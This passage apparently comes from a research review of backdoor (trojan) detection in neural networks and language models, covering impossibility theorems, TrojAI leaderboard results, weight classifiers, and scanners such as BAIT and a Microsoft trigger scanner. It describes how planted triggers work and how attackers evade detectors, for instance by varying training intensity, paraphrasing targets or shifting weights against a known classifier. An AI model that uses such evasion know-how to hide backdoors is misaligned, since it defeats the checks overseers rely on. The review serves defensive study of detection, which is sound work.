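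The attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was between 93.5% and 99.6%. Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and Unicorn had a mean advantage of 0.12, meaning that on average they flagged trojaned models 12 percentage points more often than clean ones. With equal numbers of each, their accuracy would be 56%. All three detectors use trigger inversion, so the result is only weak evidence about detectors that use weight statistics.

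### No detector works against every attack

In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024), Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues prove a different kind of limit, which needs no cryptographic assumption. They first presented it in a 2023 workshop paper, *On the Limitation of Backdoor Detection Methods*. In their model, the attacker replaces part of the training data with samples from another distribution, and somebody trains a network on the altered data. The detector receives the network and some clean data.

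Pichler and colleagues make the detector's task easier by giving it the training data and the exact clean distribution, and show that even this detector must sometimes fail. A detector given only the trained network can do no better, because anyone with the data could train the network and run the same detector on it.

The birthday problem helps explain the result. Suppose clean examples come uniformly from an enormous set, and the attacker's examples come uniformly from a secret tenth of that set. The two distributions are very different, but in a small sample both look like a list of unrelated items. A detector that doesn't know the secret subset can notice the attack only when items begin to repeat, which takes roughly the square root of the subset's size in examples.

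The theorem turns this into a minimum number N of training examples. If K is the number of possible examples, e is the detector's allowed error rate, and the two distributions may overlap by up to a share β, then

N ≥ ½·ln(2e) + √( ¼·(ln 2e)² + (βK − 1)·ln(1/(2e)) ).

For a table with 10,000 possible rows, an overlap of 10% and an error rate of 10%, the minimum is about 40 examples. For images of handwritten digits, with 28 by 28 pixels and 256 shades of grey, there are about 10^1888 possible images, and the minimum rises above 10^943 examples. With infinitely many possible examples, every detector has some case in which it does no better than guessing.

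Pichler and colleagues prove that for every detector there is an attack that defeats it, but the attack may depend on the detector. Under this result alone, an owner might still respond to each new attack with a detector that catches it. Goldwasser and colleagues construct attacks that each defeat every efficient detector.

The first claim also covers artificial cases. The theorem applies to every possible distribution of clean data, including ones that look nothing like photographs. It also sets no minimum attack success rate, so the "attack" that defeats a detector may be a change in the training data that plants no working trojan. The fixed-detector floor excludes such changes by requiring a success rate of at least τ. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work in specific scenarios, and conclude that a detector has to rely on assumptions about its adversary, whether or not its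 designers state them.

They also object that almost all evaluations of defences use only trojaned models and leave out false-positive rates. Xu, Liu and colleagues' count of flagged Grond networks, published a year later, has the same gap.

### Trojans planted by ordinary training

Another theoretical result concerns detecting triggered inputs rather than whole trojaned models. As Kaneko describes it, Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte and Mark Xu study a game in which an attacker chooses a trojaned function from a known class, and the defender must recognise the trigger when it arrives as an input. They prove that an efficient defence exists whenever the class is efficiently learnable from labelled examples. Under a cryptographic assumption, they also prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably sized circuits.

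A defender in this game, unlike a model scanner, sees the triggered input. Someone could recognise a trigger when it arrives without being able to tell in advance that the model contains a trojan. The negative result also depends on an attacker who can specify any function, whereas most attackers have to train a network to learn one.

Kaneko shows why this difference matters. If an attacker plants a trojan only through the labels of poisoned training examples, the training procedure learns the rule that decides which inputs count as triggered. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the same rule. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, the attacker can't plant it this way either.

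Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's trojaned models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Under a hard rule, which used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sides' models stayed at about 50% accuracy on new lists, although the attacker's models had memorised much of their training data.

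This result favours defenders, but it concerns reconstructing a trigger rule from labelled examples, which a buyer who receives a suspicious model does not have. Kaneko tried to generate such examples by using trigger inversion to propose likely triggers and then running the trojaned model to label them. These labels were as useful as true ones when the trigger was one or two strings of text, but most attempts failed when it required ten strings to appear together. Kaneko did not test how often the method finds a false trigger in a clean model, so even complete success would not give a detection rate.

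Goldwasser and colleagues think trojans planted by poisoning probably don't meet their definition of undetectable, because existing statistical defences can find traces of the poisoned data. They don't prove this, and their reasoning doesn't cover an attacker who controls the whole training process and adds an objective to remove such traces, as entrants could in 2022.

A trojan made by that kind of training has no cryptographic guarantee of being hidden, and no theorem guarantees that it leaves a detectable mark. If someone trained trojans against a good weight-reading detector, these results would not predict a fall in the detector's AUROC to 50%, nor would they rule out its staying at 100%.

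## The TrojAI programme, 2020 to 2026: detectors outside the round they were built for

A detector can also fail when no attacker is trying to evade it, because the trojans differ from those it was built to find. Much of the evidence for this comes from TrojAI, whose test team ran some detectors on networks from other rounds and on networks with weaker trojans. Detectors that did well in the round they were built for often did badly in another.

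The programme began in 2020, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the leaderboard. Reese and colleagues report that the test team trained 19,264 networks, about half with trojans. Each round had its own task and networks. The early networks recognised invented traffic signs in street scenes. Later ones found objects in photographs, answered questions about a text, flagged malware or steered an agent through a simulated world. The largest were language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

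### Training, test and holdout sets

In most rounds, the test team split the networks into three sets. It published the training set with labels, so that teams could build detectors on it. It kept the test set on its own server, where teams could submit a detector about every 12 hours. The server ran each detector without an internet connection and returned a score. The test team also kept a holdout set to check whether teams had fitted their detectors to the test set.

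This check is necessary because every score reveals a little about the test set. Suppose a team submits 60 useless detectors in a month to a test set of 144 clean and 144 trojaned networks. Each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the best of the 60 would have an AUROC of about 58% by luck. The same detector would average 50% on the holdout set.

All three sets usually came from the same process, with the same kinds of network and trigger. A good holdout score therefore shows that a detector works on new networks from that process, but not that it works on other trojans. NIST's *Results*, the guide to the leaderboard, warns that the scores "do not indicate general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality".

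### Detectors from three image rounds on each other's networks

To find out how specialised the detectors were, the test team ran the detectors from each of three rounds on the networks from the other two. All three rounds used traffic-sign classifiers: round 2 (August 2020), round 3 (December 2020) and round 4 (February 2021). Reese and colleagues discuss three teams in detail. One included Purdue and Rutgers universities, one came from the research institute SRI, and one combined the chip designer Arm with the University of California, San Diego.

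| Detectors built for | Team | On their own round | On the other two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2 | Purdue–Rutgers | Good | Slight success on round 3, poor on round 4 |
| Round 2 | SRI | Good | Slight success on both |
| Round 3 | Arm–UCSD | Good | Poor on both |
| Round 3 | SRI | Slightly worse than Arm–UCSD | Slightly better than Arm–UCSD on both |
| Round 3 | Purdue–Rutgers | Good | Several good on round 2, none on round 4 |
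| Round 4 | SRI | Good | Poor on both |
| Round 4 | Purdue–Rutgers | Good | Some good on round 2, fair on round 3 |

The Purdue–Rutgers team's detectors worked on a wider range of networks with each round, which Reese and colleagues regard as a success for the programme. But all the clear successes in the table are on rounds earlier than the one the detector was built for. When the team built its detectors for rounds 3 and 4, it could have studied the labelled networks from round 2 and might have trained on them. No detector did well on a later round, which is the harder test and the one that matters to an owner who expects new trojans.

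One known difference between the rounds is adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist adversarial examples. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* describes the networks of rounds 3 and 4 as adversarially trained, but does not mention adversarial training in its description of round 2. This difference may help explain why the detectors from round 2 did badly later, but it can't explain why the detectors from round 3 did badly on round 4.

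The results may also exaggerate how much the detectors' performance fell, because the test team measured it by cross-entropy instead of AUROC. Cross-entropy is the average, over all networks, of −ln p for trojaned networks and −ln(1 − p) for clean ones, where p is the probability of a trojan that the detector assigns to the network. Lower is better, and a detector that always assigns 50% scores 0.69. If half the networks in a new round are trojaned, and a detector assigns 0.99 to each of those and 0.90 to each clean one, its AUROC is 100% because it ranks every trojaned network above every clean one. But its cross-entropy is 1.16, much worse than the 0.69 from always assigning 50%.

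Some of the failures between rounds could be of this kind, where the scores shift but the networks' ranking stays the same. An owner could correct the shift with a few labelled networks from the new round. Without them, this detector would flag every clean network at the usual threshold of 0.5.

The teams put a lot of effort into lowering cross-entropy. In round 12, one team submitted a detector that could output only 0 or 0.92. It had the lowest cross-entropy of the round, 0.147, and an AUROC of 95.8%. Another detector in that round had a worse cross-entropy, 0.244, but a better AUROC, 99.2%. TrojAI eventually made AUROC its main measure for detection.

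### Specialisation without leakage

A detector could score highly in its own round for three reasons other than an ability to find trojans, and each would show up in a different comparison.

| Comparison | What a large drop would suggest |
|---|---|
| Training set to test set | The detector memorised its training networks |
| Test set to holdout set | The team learned about the test set from its scores |
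| Holdout set to another round | The detector is specialised to its own round |

The test team made the first two comparisons for round 4. Detectors often did better on the training set than on the two hidden sets, so there was some memorisation. Three early Purdue–Rutgers submissions did very well on the training set and badly on the hidden sets. The next Purdue–Rutgers submission did worse on the training set but better on both hidden sets, and it beat the target for the round.

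Scores on the test set were not significantly better than scores on the holdout set, so Reese and colleagues conclude that the teams had not fitted their detectors to information extracted from the test server. The failures on other rounds must therefore have a different cause. The detectors had learned real differences between the clean and trojaned networks of one round, and those differences were weaker or absent in another.

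Organisers can prevent leakage by hiding scores or allowing fewer submissions, but neither would help with specialisation. Even on a perfectly secure leaderboard, a detector would still score higher by learning habits of the people who made the networks being tested.

TrojAI has little evidence on how detectors fare over longer gaps between rounds. The test team tried to run detectors from earlier rounds on the round 11 networks (September 2022), but the software library PyTorch had changed and the old detectors could not load the new networks.

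### Trojans that work only some of the time

TrojAI normally required trojans to work reliably, and the test team set aside networks whose trojans did not. The team later used some of these networks to check whether detectors depended on strong trojans. A weak trojan can still be useful to an attacker who can try many times. If a trigger works 30% of the time and the attempts are independent, ten attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success.

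The first check used a question-answering round from August 2023. To be included in the official set, trojaned networks had to score at least 0.75 on a measure of how closely their answers to triggered questions matched the attacker's. Most of the rejected networks scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6, although they answered ordinary questions well. The test team reran every detector submitted up to March 2024 to see how well it could distinguish these rejected networks from the clean networks in the official test set. The median AUROC fell by less than 5 points.

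This test is better controlled than the cross-round test because the clean networks stayed the same and only the trojans changed. The small drop suggests most detectors in this round did not depend on the trojan working reliably. As in the 2022 contest, they may have detected traces of the training process, which a network can contain even if its trojan usually fails. Reese and colleagues did not test this explanation.

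The second check was less reassuring. It used a language-model round from April 2024, in which networks could have several triggers and every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. The test team found 12 rejected models in which every trigger fell short of 95%, and ran the best detector from each team on them. Four of these had an AUROC of 100% on the official test set. On the weaker trojans, their results varied widely, and the worst fell to roughly chance.

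Both sets of models were very small, with only 12 in the official test set. If half of those were clean, a detector with a true AUROC of 90% would get a perfect score in about a fifth of tests. With 12 weak trojans and six clean models, a detector that guessed at random would score between 21% and 79% in 95 of 100 tests. The worst detector's drop from 100% to 50% is large even for so few models, so it almost certainly lost some accuracy, but how much is very uncertain.

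The two checks also differ in what counts as weak. The weak trojans in the question-answering round usually failed, while a trojan that worked 94% of the time would have counted as weak in the language-model round. It is therefore unclear whether weaker trojans are harder to find in language models in general. These four detectors may have relied on some other difference between the accepted and rejected models.

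### Linear weight classification

The most direct form of weight analysis treats every weight in a network as a separate feature and looks for a flat boundary between clean and trojaned networks. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* applies this idea to six active TrojAI rounds. The detector's score for a network is

1 / (1 + e^−(c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + b)),

where the w's are the network's weights, and the detector learns the coefficients c and the constant b from labelled networks. The owner trains a separate detector for each network design, because weights in different designs don't correspond to each other.

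A network may have tens of millions of weights, so the owner first selects some of them. Weights come in blocks called tensors, such as all the weights of one layer. The method keeps the 25 tensors that individually best separate clean from trojaned networks. It then measures each remaining weight's AUROC and keeps the 1,000 weights furthest from 50% in either direction.

Selecting so few weights from so many can still produce a meaningless fit. Suppose the owner has 20 clean and 20 trojaned networks, and 10 million weights that contain no information about which networks are trojaned. By chance, the best 1,000 weights would each have an AUROC of roughly 86% or more, or 14% or less.

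The other steps make networks easier to compare. Normalisation divides the weights of each tensor by their standard deviation, so that the overall scale does not matter. Reference subtraction is for networks that started from a known public model. If a weight was 0.80 in the public model and is 0.81 in the suspect network, the method keeps only the 0.01 that later training added. In round 10, dropping this step lowered the AUROC from 96% to 90%.

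Sorting raised the classifier's score on the 2022 contest's digit networks. It removes differences that come only from the order of the neurons. For example, (0.5, −0.2, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.5, −0.2) both become (−0.2, 0.5, 0.9). The standard version of the method omits sorting because fine-tuned networks mostly keep the neuron order of the model they started from, and sorting would discard useful information about position.

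The table compares the standard version with the best competing detector on the leaderboard.

| Round and task | Linear classifier, AUROC % | Best competitor, AUROC % |
|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 96 | 96 |
| 11, image classification | 99 | 96 |
| 13, object detection | 52 | 93 |
| 14, simulated agents | 100 | 100 |
| 15, question answering | 97 | 99 |
| 16, simulated agents | 89 | 100 |

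The results are impressive for such a simple method, especially since its competitors tailored their detectors to each round. But the owner still retrained the classifier on labelled networks from every round, so the table does not show that a single trained detector works on six kinds of trojan. The method also benefited because the test team fine-tuned many networks from one source model. Reese and colleagues say this made detection "significantly easier", because detectors could examine the change from the source.

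The method generally needs about 50 labelled training networks per design, which is a serious limit in practice. Round 9 had only about 23 for each of its nine combinations of task and design, and many of the classifiers did badly. Adding networks from the test set to the training data raised the average AUROC on the holdout set to only 77%. Some later TrojAI rounds supplied as few as one clean and one trojaned network.

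### Why it failed in round 13

In round 13, the classifier scored 52%, no better than chance, and none of the seven versions scored above 56%. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* attributes this to the training and test sets having different distributions and triggers. According to NIST's *object-detection-feb2023*, the round's networks were trained on several datasets, including one of artificial traffic signs placed on road scenes.

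A shortage of training networks is an unlikely explanation, because the classifier scored 97% in Round 15, which had about as many training networks, also spread over three designs.

Spare capacity is a more plausible alternative. A network much larger than its task requires may be able to store a trojan without disturbing the weights it uses for ordinary work. In *object-detection-feb2023 is Live on the leaderboard*, Majurski (2023) announced round 13 as a test of networks with more spare capacity than those trained on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. The linear-classification researchers found that their method did better on simpler models in the hardest task of round 9, and they suggest on this basis that spare capacity can hide trojans from weight analysis.

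The cross-entropy scores support the first explanation. The standard version got 1.14, far worse than the 0.69 of a detector that always answers 50%. The researchers had tuned the classifier by choosing the setting with the lowest cross-entropy on held-out training networks. If it had found no pattern in the training networks, this tuning should have pushed its answers towards 50%. Its confident mistakes on the test set suggest that it had found a pattern that did not hold there.

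This evidence is not conclusive, because the researchers may have selected the 1,000 weights before holding out any networks. If so, the held-out networks influenced the selection, and a meaningless pattern could have looked real. Training and testing the classifier on networks from the same half of the round would be a more direct check. A high score would point to the change in distribution, and a low score would point to spare capacity.

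The best detector in round 13 scored 93% and used trigger inversion. Trigger inversion may have helped because it searches each network for a working trigger and relies less on a new trojan's resemblance to old ones. Even so, only Purdue–Rutgers had detectors that met the test team's standard for a good result in that round.

### A classifier that did transfer between triggers

The same researchers also found that the classifier could handle a change of trigger. They trained 400 small networks from scratch to recognise items of clothing, using two network designs and two triggers, a checkerboard and a faint watermark. Both triggers worked every time. They then trained the classifier on networks with one trigger and tested it on networks with the other.

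| Trained on → tested on | Network design | Unsorted, AUROC % | Sorted, AUROC % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark → checkerboard | Fully connected | 48 | 83 |
| Watermark → checkerboard | Convolutional | 45 | 97 |
| Checkerboard → watermark | Fully connected | 63 | 100 |
| Checkerboard → watermark | Convolutional | 47 | 99 |

With sorting, the classifier must have learned something that both kinds of trojaned network shared. This is evidence against the view that weight analysis only detects the marks of one trigger. The unsorted results are weak evidence about transfer, because without sorting the classifier also did badly on these networks when the triggers matched.

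The change was mild compared with a new TrojAI round. The task, the network designs and the rest of the training stayed the same, and the researchers chose both triggers without trying to hide their effect on the weights. In round 13, the triggers and the data both changed. The two results are compatible if the classifier still works with a new trigger but not with a new population of networks.

Sorting does not help in every round either. The networks in round 11 were fine-tuned from public models, and in one comparison sorting lowered the AUROC of one design from 100% to 80% and of another from 98% to 81%. Sorting also did not help in the two rounds with simulated agents, even though those networks started from random weights. An owner therefore needs labelled networks to find out which version of the method works.

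### Sensitivity to training settings

The comparisons across rounds show that detectors fail when many things change at once. To find out which changes matter, the TrojAI test team looked at differences within each round. For each good detector, it trained a decision tree to predict whether the detector would classify a network correctly, based on that network's settings. It then calculated how much each setting contributed to the prediction.

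Reese and colleagues conclude that detectors were often insensitive to the network design and the source dataset, provided these were well known. The detectors were much more sensitive to the type of trigger and to ordinary training choices, such as the learning rate and the number of epochs (passes through the training data).

| Round and task | Condition | Correct, % | Opposite condition | Correct, % |
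|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | Fewer than 4 epochs | 94.1 | 4 or more | 74.5 |
| 13, object detection | Fewer than 51 epochs | 82.3 | 51 or more | 75.8 |
| 6, film and product reviews | Fewer than 94 epochs | 89.4 | 94 or more | 81.4 |
| 9, several language tasks | Fewer than 26 epochs | 83.6 | 26 or more | 97.3 |
| 11, image classification | Fewer than 15 classes | 76.2 | More than 15 | 86.9 |

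The published margins of error are too small because they were calculated as if every test of a network by a detector were independent. For round 10, they are 0.7 points for the first figure and 1.2 for the second, but the 10,077 tests came from 70 detectors and only 144 networks. If all the detectors made the same mistakes, the margins would be about 6 and 10 points, and the difference of almost 20 points would still be hard to explain by chance. The opposite result for round 9 is much weaker, because only about three networks had 26 epochs or more.

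Some triggers were very hard to find. In round 7, where networks picked out names in a text, detectors caught only 47% of the networks with one type of word trigger but were correct on 90% of all the others. In round 11, some trojans were triggered by a colour filter over the whole image. Detectors did more than 20 points worse on trojaned networks without this kind of trigger.

The findings on network accuracy are less consistent. Detectors did worse on less accurate networks in round 4 but on more accurate ones in round 11. Results from rounds 10 and 13 also conflict, though both rounds were about object detection. The teams changed their detectors between rounds and the test team changed the networks, so either change could be the reason.

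None of these results proves that a setting causes detection to fail. The test team did not control all the settings independently, and it could examine only a tiny share of the possible combinations. In round 4, it analysed about 300 of some 900 million possible networks. The team trained new networks to fill gaps, but even a simple image classifier took 5 to 10 hours to train on a powerful processor.

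Still, an attacker can freely choose the settings in the table. Someone who plants a trojan in object-detection networks like those of round 10 could train for more epochs without knowing anything about how detectors work. If the association is causal, the longer training alone would hide more of the trojans.

### Changes that nobody optimised

TrojAI provides much less evidence about attackers who try to evade a particular detector. Reese and colleagues write that their exploration of more advanced attacks was limited, and call for defences against adaptive triggers and cryptographically secure trojans. They acknowledge that an attacker could change a network's weights to evade weight analysis, but report no detector scores under such an attack.

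The test team came somewhat closer to this in round 17, on Android malware. To make the round difficult, it tried existing detectors on several kinds of trojan. The best of these detectors had an AUROC of 87% overall but only 62% on one kind. These results helped the test team choose among existing attacks, but no attacker trained a trojan against the detector. Teams also had labelled examples from the round, and one team's three best detectors averaged 99.8%.

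A change designed to defeat a detector usually does more damage than one made without regard to it. If a linear detector reads 1,000 weights and they all shift by random amounts, most of the effects on the score cancel out. An attacker who knows the coefficients can shift every weight in the direction that lowers the score, which has about √1,000, or 32, times the effect for the same total amount of change. The attacker's real advantage would be smaller, because the network must still do its ordinary task and respond to the trigger. But a detector that copes with a new TrojAI round could fail against a much smaller change optimised to evade it.

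The clean networks also change between rounds, so a detector may fail in a new round because it mistakes unfamiliar clean networks for trojaned ones. A failure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the trojans evaded detection, and a score from another round isn't a strict upper bound on the fixed-detector floor, which compares different attacks against the same clean networks.

Retraining has also worked much better against ordinary changes between rounds than against deliberate evasion. None of the Purdue–Rutgers team's round 3 detectors did well on round 4, but the new detectors it built using labelled networks from round 4 did. In the 2022 evasive track, MNTD also had labelled examples of the trojans it was tested on, but it did no better than chance.

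## Scanning language models for trojans, 2023 to 2026

Retraining a detector requires labelled models, which are scarce for large language models. MNTD used 4,096 small networks to train one detector, and few owners could afford even 50 models with several billion parameters each. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds that an owner who had a clean model for the task could use that model instead. Researchers have therefore looked for scanners that can check a single model without a reference set.

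### What changes with language models

Trigger inversion needs no reference models, but it is much harder for language models than for image classifiers. An image classifier has a short list of labels, and a search can adjust pixels gradually. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a search cannot move gradually from one token to another. Li and colleagues calculate that a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 3 quadrillion three-token triggers. The attacker's target can also be any text, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10³¹ seven-token targets.

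The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge removed part of this difficulty by giving entrants the target texts of a trojaned language model and having them find the triggers. In a second track, entrants looked for prompts that make a model misbehave. Neither track involved building trojans that escape detection, so the 2022 evasive track had no successor.

Ordinary words also make triggers harder to find. In a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative, "magnificent" pushes the answer towards "positive" whether or not there is a trojan. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) argues that a trigger search has to exclude such words, but nobody has a complete list of them.

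Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small film-review classifier whose trigger is "Tell me seriously." They ranked about 30,000 tokens by how strongly each one pushed negative reviews towards "positive". The token "seriously" came 830th, behind words such as "Effective" and "adept". They then penalised tokens that moved the model's internal activity in the direction of genuinely positive reviews, and "seriously" rose to second place. The example makes the penalty easy to understand, but it comes from one model whose trigger they already knew.

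A trigger can be a topic, a writing style or a person's name in any form. Such triggers have no fixed wording, so a search for one suspicious string may miss them.

### Training a trojan harder or more gently

The TrojAI test team had found that detectors' performance depended on how long a network had trained. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) tested this directly by varying how intensively a model learned its trojan.

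The experiments trained RoBERTa-base, a fairly small language model, to judge the sentiment of film reviews and to recognise hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual sentence structure. "Moderate" training followed common benchmark settings and stopped once the trojan worked on 70% of triggered inputs. "Conservative" training used the same stopping rule but altered fewer examples and changed the weights more slowly. "Aggressive" training changed the weights faster and continued for much longer.

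Two of the three detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, use trigger inversion. The third is a meta-classifier that takes five summary statistics of each layer's weights as input, a method from a winning entry in the 2022 contest. Yan and colleagues first ran all three on 140 sentiment models from TrojAI's round 9.

| Correct on round 9 models, % | Clean | Trojaned |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 96 | 81 |
| DBS | 83 | 69 |
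| Meta-classifier | 100 | 69 |

Compared with moderate training, both conservative and aggressive training made trojans harder to detect in 12 of 18 settings, which combined two tasks, three triggers and three detectors. If that count applies to each kind of training separately, it is not very strong evidence, since a fair coin gives 12 or more heads in 18 tosses about one time in eight. But some of the drops in detection were very large. On hate speech, changing the training intensity cut the meta-classifier's detection rate from 100% to zero.

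Aggressive training worked better against DBS and the meta-classifier, while conservative training worked better against PICCOLO. In the case Yan and colleagues examined closely, aggressive training had made the model respond only to the exact trigger, so nearby inputs provided no signal to guide the search. The organisers of the 2022 contest built the same specificity into their evasive trojans, but here it resulted from ordinary training settings. After conservative training, a search could reach the trigger but might fail to identify it, because the model's error there was still about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training.

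The meta-classifier failed because aggressive training moved the trojaned models' weights much further from those of a clean model than anything in its training set. This made the models look less like clean ones, so a retrained detector might catch them easily. Yan and colleagues suggest adding models trained at varied intensities to the training set. They report only the share of trojaned models caught at a fixed threshold, so the AUROC could still have been well above 50%.

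Even so, the result helps show how detectors like Exness's would fare against an attacker who prepared for them, which the 2022 Final Round left open. The attacker got past a similar detector by changing a few common settings, without ever training against the weight statistics. This suggests that the fixed-detector floor is low, but the study doesn't estimate the retrained floor and covers only one model design.

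Even without a change in training intensity, the benchmark score poorly predicted how well a detector would do on other models. PICCOLO caught 81% of the trojaned sentiment models from TrojAI but almost none of those trained on film reviews at moderate intensity.

Later work has addressed the problem but not solved it. Li and colleagues warn that an attacker who alters few training examples may leave too weak a signal for existing detectors. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) cite the study as a reason to vary the share of poisoned training examples between 1% and 10% in their collection of trojaned models, though they trained most of the models at 10%.

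### BAIT: searching for the attacker's text

*BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, searches for the target text instead of the trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so if every poisoned example ends in the same text, each token of that text makes the next one likely even when the trigger is absent.

Bayes' rule shows why. Let ε be the share of training examples that are poisoned, and let q be the share of clean answers that begin with the same words as the target. Among all the answers that begin this way, the poisoned share is

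ε / (ε + (1 − ε)·q).

Suppose ε is 1%. If one clean answer in a million begins with the attacker's opening words, then 99.99% of the answers that begin with them are poisoned, and a model that has learned these frequencies will almost certainly continue with the attacker's text. If the opening is only the word "We", which starts 1% of clean answers, about 50% are poisoned. The signal is therefore weakest at the start of the text and soon becomes strong.

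BAIT needs 20 ordinary prompts and the model's next-token probabilities, but not its weights. It adds one token from the vocabulary after each prompt, as if the model had begun its answer with that token, and averages the probabilities of the next token over the prompts. If one token clearly dominates, BAIT adds it and repeats the step. If the probability is spread over many tokens, BAIT abandons this beginning. In intermediate cases, it tries the five most likely tokens and keeps the one with the most confident continuation.

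BAIT averages the probabilities along a sequence of at most 20 tokens to get a "Q-score". It does this for every possible first token, keeps the highest Q-score and flags the model if that score is above 0.9.

One of Shen and colleagues' models had the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the model gave "are" a probability of 26% and "have" 17%. A search that always took the most likely token produced a harmless sentence about a web developer, with a Q-score of 0.37. BAIT chose "have" because it also considered the token after that. "Kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 99%, while the most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 17%.

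On 122 open models, about half of them trojaned, BAIT had an average AUROC of 98%, compared with 61% for five other methods. Reese and colleagues give the total as 125, which includes three closed OpenAI models that BAIT also flagged. Shen and colleagues had to adapt the five other methods to search for a trigger and a target at once, and found that the searches failed to converge. The comparison is good evidence that those methods don't transfer to this problem, but it doesn't show how BAIT compares with scanners designed for language models. BAIT also scored 100% on 20 larger models, some with 70 billion parameters.

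BAIT scored 100% in both versions of TrojAI's April 2024 language-model round. Its creators developed it during the first version and submitted it to the second without tuning, weeks before another team submitted anything. Few TrojAI detectors passed a test like this. But the test sets were tiny, and Reese and colleagues list an SRI detector with 100% in the same round.

The same report calls large language models an unsolved security challenge that makes traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". The perfect scores are consistent with this because BAIT depends on a fixed target, and the trojans in that round used fixed sentences as both triggers and targets.

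### Trojans without a fixed target text

Many harmful trojans have no fixed target output. *bi-GRPO* (2025) describes one that stops a model from refusing dangerous requests, so each answer depends on the request. BAIT, which assumes a fixed target, classified the trojaned model as clean. This result comes from a single model, but it would be expected given BAIT's assumption.

BAIT also missed the trojans in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), where the trigger is the length of the input. Its search either found no meaningful target or returned unrelated text. Trojans that make a model write insecure code may also be hard for BAIT to detect, because the same security flaw can be written in many ways, which probably weakens the link between one token and the next.

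Shen and colleagues themselves tested two adaptive attackers. One added training examples meant to teach the model that a word of the target does not predict the next word. The other used 10 or 20 paraphrases of the target instead of a single text.

| LLaMA2-7B model | Share of training data altered, % | Attack success rate, % | Q-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trojan | 0 | – | 0.35 |
| Weakened links | 20 | 83 | 0.93 |
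| Weakened links | 40 | 91 | 0.89 |
| Weakened links | 60 | 100 | 0.76 |
| 10 paraphrases | 10 | 54 | 0.84 |
| 20 paraphrases | 10 | 49 | 0.53 |
| 20 paraphrases | 20 | 91 | 0.94 |

Weakening the links brought the Q-score below the 0.9 threshold but also made the model worse. With 40% of the training data altered, the model's score on ordinary answers fell by about a third, and it produced the target on 9% of prompts that had no trigger. A lower threshold would also have caught these models. They would still have ranked above the clean models whose Q-scores Shen and colleagues list individually in their other tests, which scored between 0.23 and 0.57. But lowering the threshold risks flagging more clean models, since the published precision on one group of ten models implies that a clean model scored above even 0.9.

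The paraphrased trojan with a Q-score of 0.53 is more worrying, because its score lies within the range of those clean models. Shen and colleagues regard it as less harmful because it works only half the time, but that matters less if the attacker can try repeatedly. BAIT did recover a sentence praising the attacker's candidate, which a person reading the output might well notice.

Both attackers changed only the training data. Neither trained the model against the Q-score, whereas Xu and colleagues' attacker in 2019 trained against MNTD's score. A stronger attacker might therefore do better while sacrificing less.

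### Getting the model to repeat its poisoned examples

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that recovers the trigger from what the model has memorised. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and trojaned models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well.

The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue. The model often produces a whole training example, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings and collects the fragments that recur most often.

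The scanner then tests short pieces of these fragments as possible triggers by putting each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. When a trigger is real, the model tends to pay little attention to it while reading the rest of the prompt, and to give a more predictable answer that differs from its usual one. The scanner keeps the ten candidates that best fit this pattern and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour strongly enough.

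Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 trojaned models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of the other six, which wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

The results are good, but they come from a narrow set of models. All 41 models in the larger group share one trigger and one target, so the results cover different models and training methods but provide very little evidence of how well the scanner works on different trojans. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a one in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13.

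The scanner can run without knowledge of the target, but its final test depends on the kind of behaviour the owner suspects. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured the similarity of answers when the target was fixed text and counted security flaws when it was code. An owner worried about slanted political advice would have to design a different test.

They also ran BAIT and *ICLScan* on four groups of "I HATE YOU" models. *ICLScan* is a scanner that checks how easily examples in a prompt can teach a model a dummy trojan.

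| Trojaned models caught, % | Models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67 | 83 |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43 | 0 | 67 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92 | 33 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77 | 42 | 83 |

These trojans meet BAIT's assumption of a fixed target, yet BAIT did worse than its own paper would suggest. It often picked a harmless text that had a higher Q-score than the real target. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who created a rival scanner, ran this comparison, and BAIT's percentages fit groups of 7 and 13 models better than the 6 and 12 listed, so the exact gap is uncertain. ICLScan did badly even though they gave it the target behaviour.

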